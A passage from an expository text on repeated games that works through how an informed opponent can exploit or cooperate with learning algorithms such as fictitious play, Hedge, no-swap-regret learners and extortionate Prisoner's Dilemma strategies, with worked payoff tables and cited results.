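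A simplified calculation shows where such a gain can come from. Suppose the learner wins by matching the opponent's side, moves its probability of heads by η each round, and needs L rounds after the opponent switches sides before its estimates favour the right action. The exploiter always shows the side that the learner is less likely to show, so it switches whenever the learner's probability of heads crosses one half. After each switch, the learner moves the wrong way for L rounds and then needs another L rounds to return to one half. The exploiter is ahead throughout and gains an average of ηL per round, which is 0.2 when η = 0.01 and L = 20.

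Without the lag, this gain disappears. A gradient learner shifts its mixed strategy in the direction that would have raised its payoff in the last round, so it reverses as soon as that direction does. *MB-AIM-FSI* (Chakraborty and Sen, 2008) tested a planner against gradient learners, and it averaged 0 in matching pennies, the same as in equilibrium.

The planner did much better in Chicken. In the version used, a player gets 4 for daring against a player who yields, 2 for yielding to a player who dares, 3 if both yield and 1 if both dare. The gradient learner becomes more likely to yield whenever its opponent yields less than half the time, so the planner keeps daring. With a step size of 0.01, even a learner that starts out certain to dare is certain to yield after 100 rounds. The planner averaged close to 4, while two copies of the learner averaged about 2 against each other.

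The planner needed a lot of information for this. Chakraborty and Sen showed it the learner's mixed strategy after every round and gave it a simulator of the learner's update rule. Since the learner's next strategy depends only on the two current strategies, the planner faces a Markov decision process, a standard planning problem in which each action earns a reward and changes the state. The planner solved this problem approximately by reinforcement learning. The approximation failed when the learner started with less than a 20% chance of yielding. In those cases the planner yielded, and play settled on the outcome that favoured the learner.

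The tests covered all 57 structurally distinct two-by-two games in which the players strictly rank the outcomes and disagree about the best one. The planner beat the learner's self-play average in most of them. Its margins were particularly large in four games with several equilibria, where it gained by choosing the equilibrium.

A second version, which had no simulator, played 8,000 episodes of 100 rounds against opponents drawn at random from three learning algorithms. It recorded how they reacted and matched each new opponent to a stored model. It still earned more than the three algorithms in most games. An outsider can therefore partly replace knowledge of the design with experience playing similar opponents.

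Fictitious play is easier to exploit than either kind of hill-climber. Munoz de Cote and Jennings (2010), in *Planning Against Fictitious Players in Repeated Normal Form Games*, use a zero-sum game with these payoffs for the planner:

| | Learner plays 1 | Learner plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner plays 1** | −1 | 2 |
| **Planner plays 2** | 2 | −2 |

In equilibrium, the planner plays action 1 with probability 4/7 and gets an average payoff of 2/7, or about 0.29. Against fictitious play, the planner only needs to know the learner's payoffs and its own past moves to predict the learner's moves. The learner plays 1 if the planner has played action 1 in more than 4/7 of the rounds so far, plays 2 if the share is lower, and tosses a coin if it is exactly 4/7.

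If the share starts at exactly 4/7, the planner can play 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. In the first round the learner tosses a coin, so the planner expects 0.5 points. The planner's 1 pushes the share above 4/7, so the learner plays 1 next, and the planner earns 2 points by playing 2. The share is now below 4/7, so the learner plays 2, and the planner earns another 2 points by playing 1. This continues until the seventh round, when the share returns to 4/7. Over the seven rounds the planner earns an expected 12.5 points, an average of about 1.79 per round.

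Munoz de Cote and Jennings find such cycles by searching only sequences with the right number of each action. There are 35 such sequences here, and the planner can find the best one in polynomial time. A learner that remembers only two rounds does even worse, because the planner can repeat 1, 1, 2 and earn 2 every round, the highest payoff in the table. Their procedure for fictitious play covers only games with two actions per player.

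### What an outsider can secure by committing

Fictitious play loses so much because it is not a no-regret algorithm. For no-regret learners, the natural benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to a possibly random action to which the other player best-responds. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, show that an informed opponent can average almost this much against any no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. The opponent doesn't need to know which no-regret algorithm the learner uses.

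The plan is to play the Stackelberg strategy with a small adjustment that makes the intended reply strictly better than the alternatives. In the Stackelberg game, if Row plays Up with probability p, Column earns 1 − p from Left and 2p from Right, so Right is a best response once p reaches 1/3. Row earns 4 − p when Column plays Right, so Row does best at p = 1/3. The Stackelberg value is therefore 11/3, or about 3.67, which is more than the 3 that Row earns by always playing Up.

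At p = 1/3 Column is indifferent, so Row plays Up slightly more often, say with probability 0.35. Column then earns 0.70 from Right and 0.65 from Left, so its regret grows by 0.05 each time it plays Left. If its total regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000, it can play Left in at most 20,000 of them. Row averages 3.65 in all the others.

An opponent who commits to a mixed strategy is stationary and so belongs to the target class. Because the learner is designed to best-respond to stationary opponents, an opponent can obtain the Stackelberg value without leaving the class. Any payoff above that value is a gain from non-stationary play.

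### When the outsider can gain no more

Deng and colleagues prove three upper limits on what an outsider can gain against a no-regret learner. One is that in a constant-sum game, the outsider cannot average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. In such a game, the Stackelberg value equals the value of the game. However often the outsider used each action, some fixed reply would have held its average payoff to that value or less. The learner does nearly as well as that reply, and because the payoffs sum to a constant, the outsider can do only slightly better than it would have against that reply.

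Hedge, a standard no-regret algorithm, plays each action with a probability proportional to exp(η × the action's cumulative payoff), where η is the learning rate. In the zero-sum game above, payoffs span 4 points, so with a well-tuned learning rate Hedge's regret over T rounds is at most 4√(T ln 2 / 2). For 10,000 rounds that is about 235 points, or 0.024 per round. An outsider that knows everything about Hedge can therefore average at most 0.31 per round, compared with 1.79 against fictitious play.

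The best plan against Hedge still looks much like the plan against fictitious play. *The Optimal Strategy Against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (Guo and Mu, 2023) studies zero-sum games in which each player has two actions and neither action is dominant. Hedge's mixed strategy depends only on the accumulated payoff difference between its actions, so the outsider always knows it exactly. If the outsider best responds to this strategy each round, play becomes periodic after an opening phase. In the game above, the formula gives a period of seven rounds. The optimal plan also repeats every seven rounds, except for a short stretch at the end, but uses a different sequence of actions.

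In zero-sum games, however, optimising gains little over this round-by-round best response. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that the best response earns at least the value of the game and falls short of the optimum by no more than the learner's regret bound.

The second upper limit applies to every two-player game but requires a stronger learner. A no-swap-regret learner does as well, on average, as if it had replaced each action with the best alternative for the rounds in which it played that action. If the learner plays an action b in a substantial share of the rounds, b must therefore be close to a best response to the outsider's average play in those rounds. A leader could have committed to that average play, so the outsider's payoff over those rounds is at most about the Stackelberg value. The same is true of every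 other group of rounds, and therefore of the whole game.

The third limit applies to games in which the learner has only two actions. A learner can swap two actions in three ways: always play the first, always play the second, or exchange them. The regret for the exchange is the sum of the regrets for the two fixed actions, so a no-regret learner has no swap regret either. The Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stackelberg game all have two actions per player. Against a no-regret learner, an outsider therefore can't improve on daring every round in Chicken or average more than 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

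### Beating the Stackelberg value

With three actions, the outsider can do better against many popular algorithms. The result applies to mean-based learners, which rarely play an action whose cumulative payoff is well behind that of another action. Hedge and many other standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based. Deng and colleagues prove the result using the following game, where the small top-left payoff is set here to 0.1. The outsider chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

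| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The outsider would like to play Bottom against Right, but it cannot bring about that outcome by committing to a strategy. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the outsider loses 2. If it plays Bottom at most half the time, its average payoff is at most 0 whichever column the learner plays. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

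Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest cumulative payoff, a simplified version of what mean-based learners do. We ignore the first round, when all three actions are tied.

1. In rounds 1 to 500 the outsider plays Top. Left gains 0.1 per round, Right stays at 0 and Mid loses 1 per round. The learner plays Left, and the outsider earns 0. At the end of this phase, the cumulative payoffs are 50 for Left, 0 for Right and −500 for Mid.
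2. In rounds 501 to 550 the outsider plays Bottom. The learner keeps playing Left while its cumulative payoff falls from 50 to 0. The outsider still earns 0.
3. In rounds 551 to 1,000 the outsider continues with Bottom. Left is now negative. Mid gains 1 per round, but it started so far behind that it only draws level with Right at the very end. The learner plays Right, and the outsider earns 2 per round.

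The outsider earns about 900 points, or 0.9 per round, whereas commitment would have earned 0. As the payoff in the top left shrinks, the average approaches 1. The learner earns 0 in total. Always playing Right or always playing Mid would also have earned it 0, and always playing Left would have earned it −450, so it has no regret. But it does have swap regret, because Mid would have earned it 450 points in the 450 rounds in which it played Right. A no-swap-regret learner would have moved to Mid during the last phase, and the outsider would have lost 2 per round.

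The same idea extends to other games. The learner's next move depends on its cumulative payoffs, so the outsider can treat those totals as a position in space and plan a path for it. The space is divided into regions according to which action has the highest total. In the example, the position moves through the region for Left, crosses into the region for Right, and stops at the border with Mid. Deng and colleagues show that the payoff from the best path is the most an outsider can guarantee with a preplanned sequence against every mean-based learner. They conjecture that some best path either has at most as many steps as the learner has actions or repeats a loop of that length on a constant or growing scale.

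The gains can be large. Braverman and colleagues showed that a seller can design a changing auction that takes the entire surplus of a bidder who uses a mean-based algorithm, as Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) recount in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026), part of a line of work on protecting bidders, uses the structure of auctions to cap the seller's revenue and does not aim for a guarantee in all games.

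### Limits of the no-swap-regret guarantee

The theorem for no-swap-regret learners describes the long run. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that the leader's payoff may fall to the Stackelberg value very slowly as the learner's swap regret vanishes. The Stackelberg game suggests one reason. If Column has an average regret of r, Row can play Up a little less than a third of the time and still get Right as the reply, gaining r/3. If Column's payoffs in this choice were a hundredth as large and its regret bound stayed the same, Row could gain 33r, because Column would lose very little by playing the wrong action. The paper also notes that games with private information and games with several moves per round require conditions stronger than no swap regret.

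Several learners can be exploitable together even if each has no swap regret, so a designer who tests one copy of an algorithm at a time can miss the problem. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) gives an example in which two learners each want to match the outsider's choice of 0 or 1, and the outsider earns 1 whenever the learners differ from each other. Both learners use the Blum–Mansour algorithm, which guarantees no swap regret, and they draw their actions independently. The proof shows that an outsider who alternates between 0 and 1 keeps a positive gain per round however long the game lasts.

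All of these calculations also assume that the outsider knows the learner's payoffs, but a learner can make them harder to infer. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes a no-swap-regret learner that acts as if it had a different payoff table and punishes the outsider for playing close to the outsider's Stackelberg strategy. The outsider may then abandon that strategy even though it was right. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025), the learner resists by giving up some payoff while the outsider explores, but keeps the total loss small enough to remain a no-regret learner.

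### The menu an algorithm offers

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues compare algorithms without going through every possible plan against each one. They consider only how often each pair of actions occurs over a long game, which determines both players' average payoffs. An algorithm's menu is the set of all frequencies that some opponent could produce against it, together with all their mixtures. The learner sets the menu by choosing an algorithm, and the outsider picks the frequencies it likes best from that menu.

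A closed, convex set of frequencies is the menu of some algorithm if and only if, for every mixed strategy x of the opponent, it contains the outcome in which the opponent plays x and the learner plays some fixed reply y. This condition is necessary because the opponent might play x forever. It also implies that a designer can add any outcome to an existing menu. The learner and the opponent follow a schedule that produces the new outcome, and if the opponent ever deviates from the schedule, the learner switches permanently to the original algorithm.

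In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a no-swap-regret learner defects in every item on its menu, so the opponent's best choice is to defect as well, and both get 1. If the menu also includes mutual cooperation, the opponent picks that and both get 3. The resulting algorithm is grim trigger, which isn't a no-regret algorithm because defecting against an opponent that always cooperates would have earned 5.

If the learner has no weakly dominated actions, all no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, which consists of the outcomes in which the learner best-responds to some mixed strategy of the opponent, and mixtures of those outcomes. The menu of any other no-regret algorithm contains this one and may contain more. In Chicken, the outcome in which the opponent dares and the learner yields is on the shared menu, so it is on every no-regret algorithm's menu, and a self-interested opponent chooses it.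 A designer can remove it only by giving up the no-regret guarantee and having the learner dare at least sometimes against a player who always dares.

Menus can also be used to rank algorithms when the designer doesn't know the opponent's payoffs. One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if the learner earns at least as much with it whatever the opponent's payoffs are, and strictly more for some of them. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that every no-swap-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal, while Hedge and related algorithms are dominated in some games.

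By their criterion, a no-regret menu with finitely many corners is Pareto-optimal if and only if its worst items for the learner are the same as those on the no-swap-regret menu. In the three-action game, the learner's lowest payoff on the no-swap-regret menu is 0. The plan of 500 Tops and 500 Bottoms also leaves a mean-based learner with 0, but through an outcome that isn't on the no-swap-regret menu. The mean-based learner's menu therefore includes an extra item that gives the learner the lowest possible payoff and that some opponents will want.

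A larger menu can also benefit the learner. There are infinitely many Pareto-optimal menus, and in some contract settings both sides earn more when the learner uses an algorithm that its opponent can steer. Whether the outsider gains at the learner's expense therefore depends on the game. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that designers start from the no-swap-regret menu and add outcomes that would be good for the learner.

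### Designing for opponents with unknown payoffs

A designer often has some idea of the opponent's interests. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) assume that the opponent is one of k types, each with its own payoffs, and that the learner knows the probability of each. The opponent knows the learner's algorithm and plays the best plan against it. If the learner must use a no-regret algorithm, the designer can find the best one in time polynomial in k and the size of the game.

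The method assigns one outcome to each type and chooses the assignment that gives the learner the highest expected payoff. The outcomes have to meet three conditions:

- each leaves the learner without regret
- no type prefers an outcome meant for another type
- every type gets at least its Stackelberg value, since the no-swap-regret menu is always available to it

These constraints are linear, so the designer can solve the problem as a linear program. The resulting algorithm offers the chosen outcomes directly and switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm if the opponent deviates.

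Without the no-regret requirement the learner may earn more, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the computation becomes harder. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues can get within ε of the optimum in time

(mnk/ε)^O(min(mn, k))

where m and n are the numbers of actions. This is practical only if the game is small or there are few types. Deciding whether any algorithm can hold every type to a given list of payoffs is NP-hard, which means that an efficient general method would also solve many problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. There is an exception for a designer who only cares about the worst type. In that case, an efficient algorithm converges to the best achievable payoff, even though it never computes what that payoff is. It starts with optimistic assumptions about which menus it can enforce and revises them when play proves them wrong.

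### How hard the best plan is to compute

An outsider faces computational limits too. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can find a near-optimal plan against Hedge in every game. The shortfall is a constant amount per round, so the average shortfall doesn't shrink in longer games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend this result to a broad class of mean-based learners, and to outsiders that use mixed strategies and tailor their method to one known learner.

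The proof builds a game from a graph. The outsider activates a vertex and then collects payoff from it. If the outsider has activated two neighbouring vertices, one of the learner's "alarm" actions becomes its leading action and the payoff stops. A good plan therefore has to activate many vertices, no two of them neighbours, and finding such a set is NP-hard even approximately.

This hardness result gives users less protection than it may seem to. The hard games grow with the number of rounds, while many real applications involve a fixed game with a few actions. The theorem also shows only that plans very close to the optimum are hard to compute. In the proof by Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, the allowed shortfall is at most 1/48 of the outsider's payoff range per round. An outsider that falls short by 5% of the range may still take far more than the Stackelberg value, and the Stackelberg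 strategy is easy to compute. Hardness is perhaps a bigger problem for an auditor, who may find a profitable plan against a mean-based learner but can't generally be sure that it is the best one.

### What a designer can compute

Two numbers describe the result of an attack. Write M for the menu, φ for an item on it, and u_O and u_L for the payoffs of the outsider and the learner. The outsider's best payoff and the learner's payoff at that point are

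V_O = max over φ in M of u_O(φ)

V_L = max of u_L(φ) over the φ in M for which u_O(φ) = V_O

The second formula breaks ties in the learner's favour, so a cautious designer should also look at the least favourable tie.

For a no-swap-regret learner, V_O is the Stackelberg value, which can be found by solving one small linear program per learner action. The program for action b finds the mixed strategy that earns the outsider the most against b, subject to b being a best response to it. V_O is the largest of these payoffs over all b.

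There is also an upper limit for every safe learner, whatever its algorithm. Among all payoff pairs that the players could reach by mixing outcomes, take those that give the learner at least its security value, and find the highest payoff for the outsider. In the long run the outsider can exceed this only by an amount that shrinks with the safety error ε. Both calculations are easy for the three standard games:

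| Game and learner | Outsider's best payoff against a no-swap-regret learner | Learner's payoff at that point | Upper limit for the outsider against any safe learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 | 13/3 ≈ 4.33 |
| Chicken | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Stackelberg game, learner is Column | 11/3 ≈ 3.67 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 11/3 ≈ 3.67 |
| Stackelberg game, learner is Row | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In every row of the table, the learner ends up with exactly its security value. The third row also changes the outcome of the example most favourable to the 2007 reply, in which Column gained because Row led by always playing Up. An informed Row player would instead use the optimal mixture, which raises Row's average payoff by 2/3 and lowers Column's by 4/3, leaving Column worse off than if Row had never tried to lead.

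The gap between the second and last columns shows how much the outsider's payoff depends on the learner's algorithm. In Chicken there is no gap, since daring against a learner that yields gives the outsider the highest payoff in the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the gap is large. The leader from the previous section that rewards cooperation 51% of the time earns 3.98 against a learner that targets opponents with a one-round memory, close to the limit of 4.33. In the three-action game, where the limit is 2, the outsider gets 0 against a no-swap-regret learner and about 0.9 against a mean-based one.

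Algorithms with wider target classes, such as PCM(A) and CMLeS, have no comparable formula for the menu, but a designer can still bound V_O from above and below. The payoff table gives the upper bound, provided that the safety proof covers the algorithm as implemented. Any specific plan, whether an auditor derives it by hand or trains an exploiter to find it, gives a lower bound.

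## Deciding whether the exposure harms or helps

Powers and colleagues replied to the objection that an opponent who knows their algorithm might use the knowledge to coordinate with it. A designer can check this for a given game, by calculation or by experiment:

1. Find the informed outsider's best plan against the learner and record what both players earn.
2. Replace the outsider with one that does not know the design and record both payoffs again. Possible stand-ins are a copy of the learner, a player that always takes its best single-round action, and a conditional cooperator such as Tit-for-Tat. Keep their results separate, because the verdict may depend on the stand-in.
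3. Calculate the learner's security value and its fair value.
4. Compare the learner's payoff from step 1 with the other three numbers.

If the learner earns less than its security value, its safety guarantee has failed. If it earns at least the security value but less than it did against the uninformed outsider, the exposure harmed it even though the guarantee held. If it earns more than it did against the uninformed outsider, the exposure helped, and comparing its payoff with the fair value shows whether it got a reasonable share of the gain. The two players have coordinated only if the outsider is better off too.

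### Two commitments in one game

In the Stackelberg game, a Row player who always plays Up raises Row's payoff from 2 to 3 and Column's from 1 to 2. Shoham and colleagues describe this as play that benefits both.

They do not consider a Row player who mixes the two actions, playing Up with probability p. Column still answers with Right as long as p is at least 1/3, and the payoff table gives both players' averages:

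| Row's probability of Up | Column's reply | Row earns | Column earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uninformed) | Left | 2 | 1 |
| 1/3 | Right | 3.67 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | Right | 3.50 | 1 |
| 8/9 | Right | 3.11 | 1.78 |
| 1 | Right | 3 | 2 |

Row does best at p = 1/3, which leaves Column with only its security value. Column gains from Row's knowledge only if p is above 1/2 and reaches its fair value only if p is at least 8/9. Depending on the commitment, a learner with the same weakness can therefore gain 1 point per round or lose a third of a point.

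At p = 1/2, Row still gets 90% of the largest possible gain, and Column is no worse off than before. But a Row player who cares only about its own payoff has no reason to stop at p = 1/2.

The learner's design affects which commitments Row can make. If Column responds only to overall frequencies, Row can repeat the cycle Up, Down, Down instead of randomising. A Column player that remembers the last few rounds would see the pattern, answer Up with Right and Down with Left, and average 1.33. Row would average only 2.33, so it has to randomise against this learner.

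The exposure is much less dangerous when the learner is Row. If Row targets only stationary opponents, it always plays Down, because Down is better against any fixed mixture. No opponent can lead it, and the payoffs stay at 2 and 1. If Row instead targets opponents with a memory of one round, an informed Column can play Right after Up and Left after Down. Row then averages 3 by always playing Up, 2 by always playing Down, and 2.5 by alternating. Its best response is always to play Up, which gains both players a point. Column has no reason to try a harsher plan, since 2 is the most it can earn in this game.

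### Extortion in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an outsider can tie its payoff to the learner's so that the learner can raise its own payoff only by raising the outsider's even more. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how to do this with a memory of just one round.

Let p₁ be the probability that the outsider cooperates after both players cooperated, p₂ after only the outsider did, p₃ after only the learner did, and p₄ after neither did. Let v₁ to v₄ be the long-run shares of rounds with those four outcomes. The outsider cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. Since each outcome determines the chance of cooperation in the next round, this share must also equal p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. Subtracting one expression from the other gives

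(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0

This holds whatever the learner does. The outsider can now choose its four probabilities so that the coefficient for each outcome is proportional to

(outsider's payoff − 1) − χ · (learner's payoff − 1)

where 1 is the payoff from mutual defection and χ is the extortion factor. The long-run averages must then satisfy the same relation, so the outsider's gain over mutual defection is always χ times the learner's. Press and Dyson derive the result from a determinant that becomes zero, and call the strategies zero-determinant strategies. Their example with χ = 3 is:

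| Last round | Outsider's payoff − 1 | Learner's payoff − 1 | Outsider's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | 11/13 |
| Only the outsider cooperated | −1 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Only the learner cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner does best by cooperating every time. The outsider then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4, which gives the learner an average of 21/11 (about 1.91) and the outsider 41/11 (about 3.73). If the learner always defects, both end up with 1.

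The leader described earlier, which rewarded cooperation 51% of the time, also took most of the gain, but it relied on the learner finding the best response. Under extortion the two payoffs always rise together, so a learner that improves its own payoff in small steps also raises the outsider's. Press and Dyson tested this with an extortion factor of 5 and a learner that repeatedly adjusted its strategy to raise its payoff. In every run the learner ended at full cooperation, with payoffs of about 1.59 for itself and 3.94 for the outsider. They did not prove that this happens from every starting point.

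Remembering more rounds doesn't help the learner. Press and Dyson prove that against an opponent who remembers one round, any strategy with a longer memory produces the same average scores as some one-round strategy. PCM(A) and CMLeS, which target opponents with memory, should therefore learn to cooperate with the extortioner and earn 1.91. If PCM(S) labels the extortioner as stationary, it would defect and earn 1, which would deny the extortioner its profit but leave the user of PCM(S) worse off.

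The learner's payoff of 1.91 is between its security value of 1 and the fair value of 3. Whether the exposure harmed it depends on the stand-in chosen in step 2. Against an uninformed outsider that always defects, the learner would have earned 1, so the exposure raised its payoff by 0.91 per round. Against one that plays Tit-for-Tat, it would have earned 3, so the exposure lowered its payoff by 1.09. As the extortion factor grows, the outsider's payoff approaches 13/3 and the learner's approaches 1, so the learner's possible gain shrinks to zero and its possible loss grows.

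The same mathematics also has less harmful uses. With a factor of 1, one of these strategies is Tit-for-Tat, which gives both players equal payoffs. Another family lets the outsider fix the learner's average payoff at any value from 1 to 3, whatever the learner does. By varying that value slowly, the outsider could reward the learner for almost any pattern of play. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, extend the theory to settings that earlier work had left unclear, including games where later rounds count for less.

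A learner might refuse to cooperate, hoping that the outsider will ask for less. Press and Dyson point out that this makes sense only if the outsider is watching and might change its strategy. Against a program left running unattended, refusal only lowers the learner's own payoff. Laboratory results in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* fit this argument. When people played for long enough and knew that their opponent was a computer, an extortionate program earned more than a generous one, and more than half of the extortionate players averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. Once people had learned how the game worked, they cooperated about as often with the extortionate programs as with the generous ones.

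### Bully and Godfather

*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) defines two simple leaders that work in any two-player game. One of them, Bully, works out the follower's best response j(i) to each of its own actions i, then always plays the action that maximises its own payoff M₁(i, j(i)). In the Stackelberg game, a Bully playing as Row would get 3 from Up and 2 from Down, so it plays Up. Column benefits only because Bully never mixes its actions.

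Godfather looks for a targetable pair, a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security values. It plays its half of the pair in the first round and after any round in which the follower plays the other half. Otherwise it holds the follower to the follower's security value, even if this lowers its own payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this strategy is Tit-for-Tat.

Littman and Stone tested both leaders against Q-learners, which estimate the long-term value of each action from experience and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. One version had no memory, while the other remembered its own last action. To keep exploring, both chose a random action 10% of the time. Littman and Stone ran each pairing 100 times for 30,000 rounds and averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds of each run.

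In all four games, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, so the fair value is 3. The games differ in what the players get when only one cooperates. Littman and Stone report the leaders' payoffs. The learner's payoffs against Bully and Godfather below are calculated from the payoff tables, assuming that the learner settles on its best response and takes the other action 5% of the time. The same calculation reproduces the leaders' reported payoffs to within 0.01.

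| Game | Lone cooperator, lone defector | Learner against a copy | Learner against Bully | Learner against Godfather | Security value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | 2, 0 | 2.80 | 2.85 | 2.81 | 2 |
| Assurance | 0, 2 | 1.66 | 2.95 | 2.81 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0, 5 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 2.95 | 1 |
| Chicken | 1.5, 3.5 | 2.87 | 1.48 | 2.95 | 1.5 |

These figures are for the learner that remembers its last action. The assurance game supports the 2007 reply most clearly. Two learners often settle on mutual defection, because defecting is safer when the other player is unpredictable. Bully always cooperates in this game, so the learner soon does too, and its payoff nearly doubles. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Godfather more than doubles the learner's payoff.

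In Chicken, the learner does best against Godfather, but a selfish outsider would choose Bully, which earns about 3.37 compared with Godfather's 2.95. Against Bully, the learner earns about half of what it earned against a copy of itself. A selfish outsider may not choose Godfather in the Prisoner's Dilemma either, since an extortioner can earn more than 3 against a learner that finds its best response. An experiment with friendly leaders shows that an exposed learner can benefit, but gives little evidence about which leaders it will meet.

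Some learners are too simple to benefit from a threat. The Q-learner without memory can't connect Godfather's punishment with its own previous action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Godfather averaged only 1.38 against it, compared with 2.95 against the learner with memory. Giving a learner more memory can therefore make it easier to cooperate with as well as to extort.

Even when leader and follower both gain, someone else may lose. Littman and Stone were partly interested in spectrum auctions, in which bidders may not discuss their plans but can threaten each other through their bids. In their example, two bidders compete for two items that each bidder values at $4, and prices start at $1 and stop at $3. If each bids on one item, each makes $3. If both bid on both items, each expects to make only $1. Coordination cuts the seller's revenue from $6 to $2.

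### When both players are exposed

In the cases so far, one player adapts and the other exploits that adaptation. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs improve their strategies through trial and error, have also studied what happens when both players try to shape each other's learning.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes a naive learner as one that updates its strategy after each batch of games without accounting for its opponent's learning. A learning-aware player chooses its play to influence the naive learner's updates. The first well-known method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), calculates how a small change in the player's strategy would alter the opponent's next update. This requires an assumption about how the opponent learns, and that assumption fails if the opponent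 is also learning-aware.

A later method, model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), treats a long series of games as a single problem instead of making this calculation. The opponent updates its strategy between games, and M-FOS learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward over the whole series.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that M-FOS gives too much weight to the game in progress. Suppose the naive learner updates its strategy after a batch of 1,000 games. One action by the shaper changes the update by only about a thousandth, but the update affects all 1,000 games in the next batch. Their method, COALA-PG, counts the later payoffs from every game in the batch and scales down the payoff from the current game to match. It also sums the learning signals from parallel games, because averaging them would make the small effect of each action disappear in large batches.

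Earlier studies found that adding a learning-aware player to a group of naive learners often left everyone better off, because that player kept the group from settling on mutual defection. Two LOLA players could also learn to cooperate, which was harder to explain. Meulemans and colleagues trace this cooperation to extortion. A learning-aware player does best against a naive learner by extorting it. When two players that have learned to extort meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and neither can keep the larger share.

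Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested whether this happens without any method designed to shape opponents. Their agents are small neural networks that play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. In each round, both players get 1 point if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. In training, each agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with random strategies that depend only on the previous round. The agent isn't told which kind of opponent it faces and has to infer this during the game. The agents therefore adapt quickly within each game and slowly through training.

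Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. A2C is a standard method that reinforces actions that turned out better than expected. Their own method, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict how a game will continue, simulates the next 15 rounds, and shifts play towards actions with better predicted results. With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

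The learning agents stopped cooperating and ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues removed the need to adapt. In one variant, the researchers told each agent at the start of a game what kind of opponent it faced. In another, they trained agents only against other learning agents. The result is unusually direct evidence for the 2007 reply, because agents that did not have to infer their opponent's strategy during play, and so were presumably harder to influence, did worse against each other.

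Weis and colleagues then examined the process in stages:

- They trained an agent only against the simple opponents. It learned to identify each one and play a best response within a single game.
- They froze this agent, so that it could still adapt during a game but no longer changed between games, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it. With PPI the extortioner averaged about 0.9, and with A2C about 1.25.
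- They trained two extortioners against each other. With PPI, both moved to cooperation. With A2C, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

The payoff table implies that if the A2C extortioner averages 1.25, the frozen agent can average at most 0.5, half of what it would get from mutual cooperation. The PPI extortioner earned more than its opponent but less than 1, the payoff for mutual cooperation, so both did worse than if they had cooperated.

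A published algorithm such as PCM(A) resembles the frozen agent. It adapts to its opponent during a game, but its design stays the same between games, while an informed outsider can keep improving its own plan. In these experiments, that arrangement led to extortion. Cooperation followed when both players were exposed and both could change in response to how the other treated them. The cooperative result therefore applies to an algorithm like PCM(A) only if its designer keeps revising it or the opponent is similarly exposed.

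The evidence also comes from one two-player game and small networks. Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models might learn to cooperate in the same way, because these models also adapt to what happens during an interaction and train on varied behaviour, but the researchers did not test any such models.

### When the reply holds

The 2007 reply holds if the players' interests are aligned enough, the outsider's commitment leaves the learner better off than it would otherwise be, and the players agree on who leads.

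A designer can check alignment by finding what the learner earns when an outsider reaches the upper limit, calculated in the previous section, on what it can earn against any safe learner. An outsider that can make any commitment would aim for this outcome.

| Game and learner | Outsider's highest payoff | Learner's payoff at that point | Learner's payoff with an uninformed outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
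| Assurance, either player | 3 | 3 | 1 if both play safe |
| Stackelberg game, learner is Row | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Stackelberg game, learner is Column | 3.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
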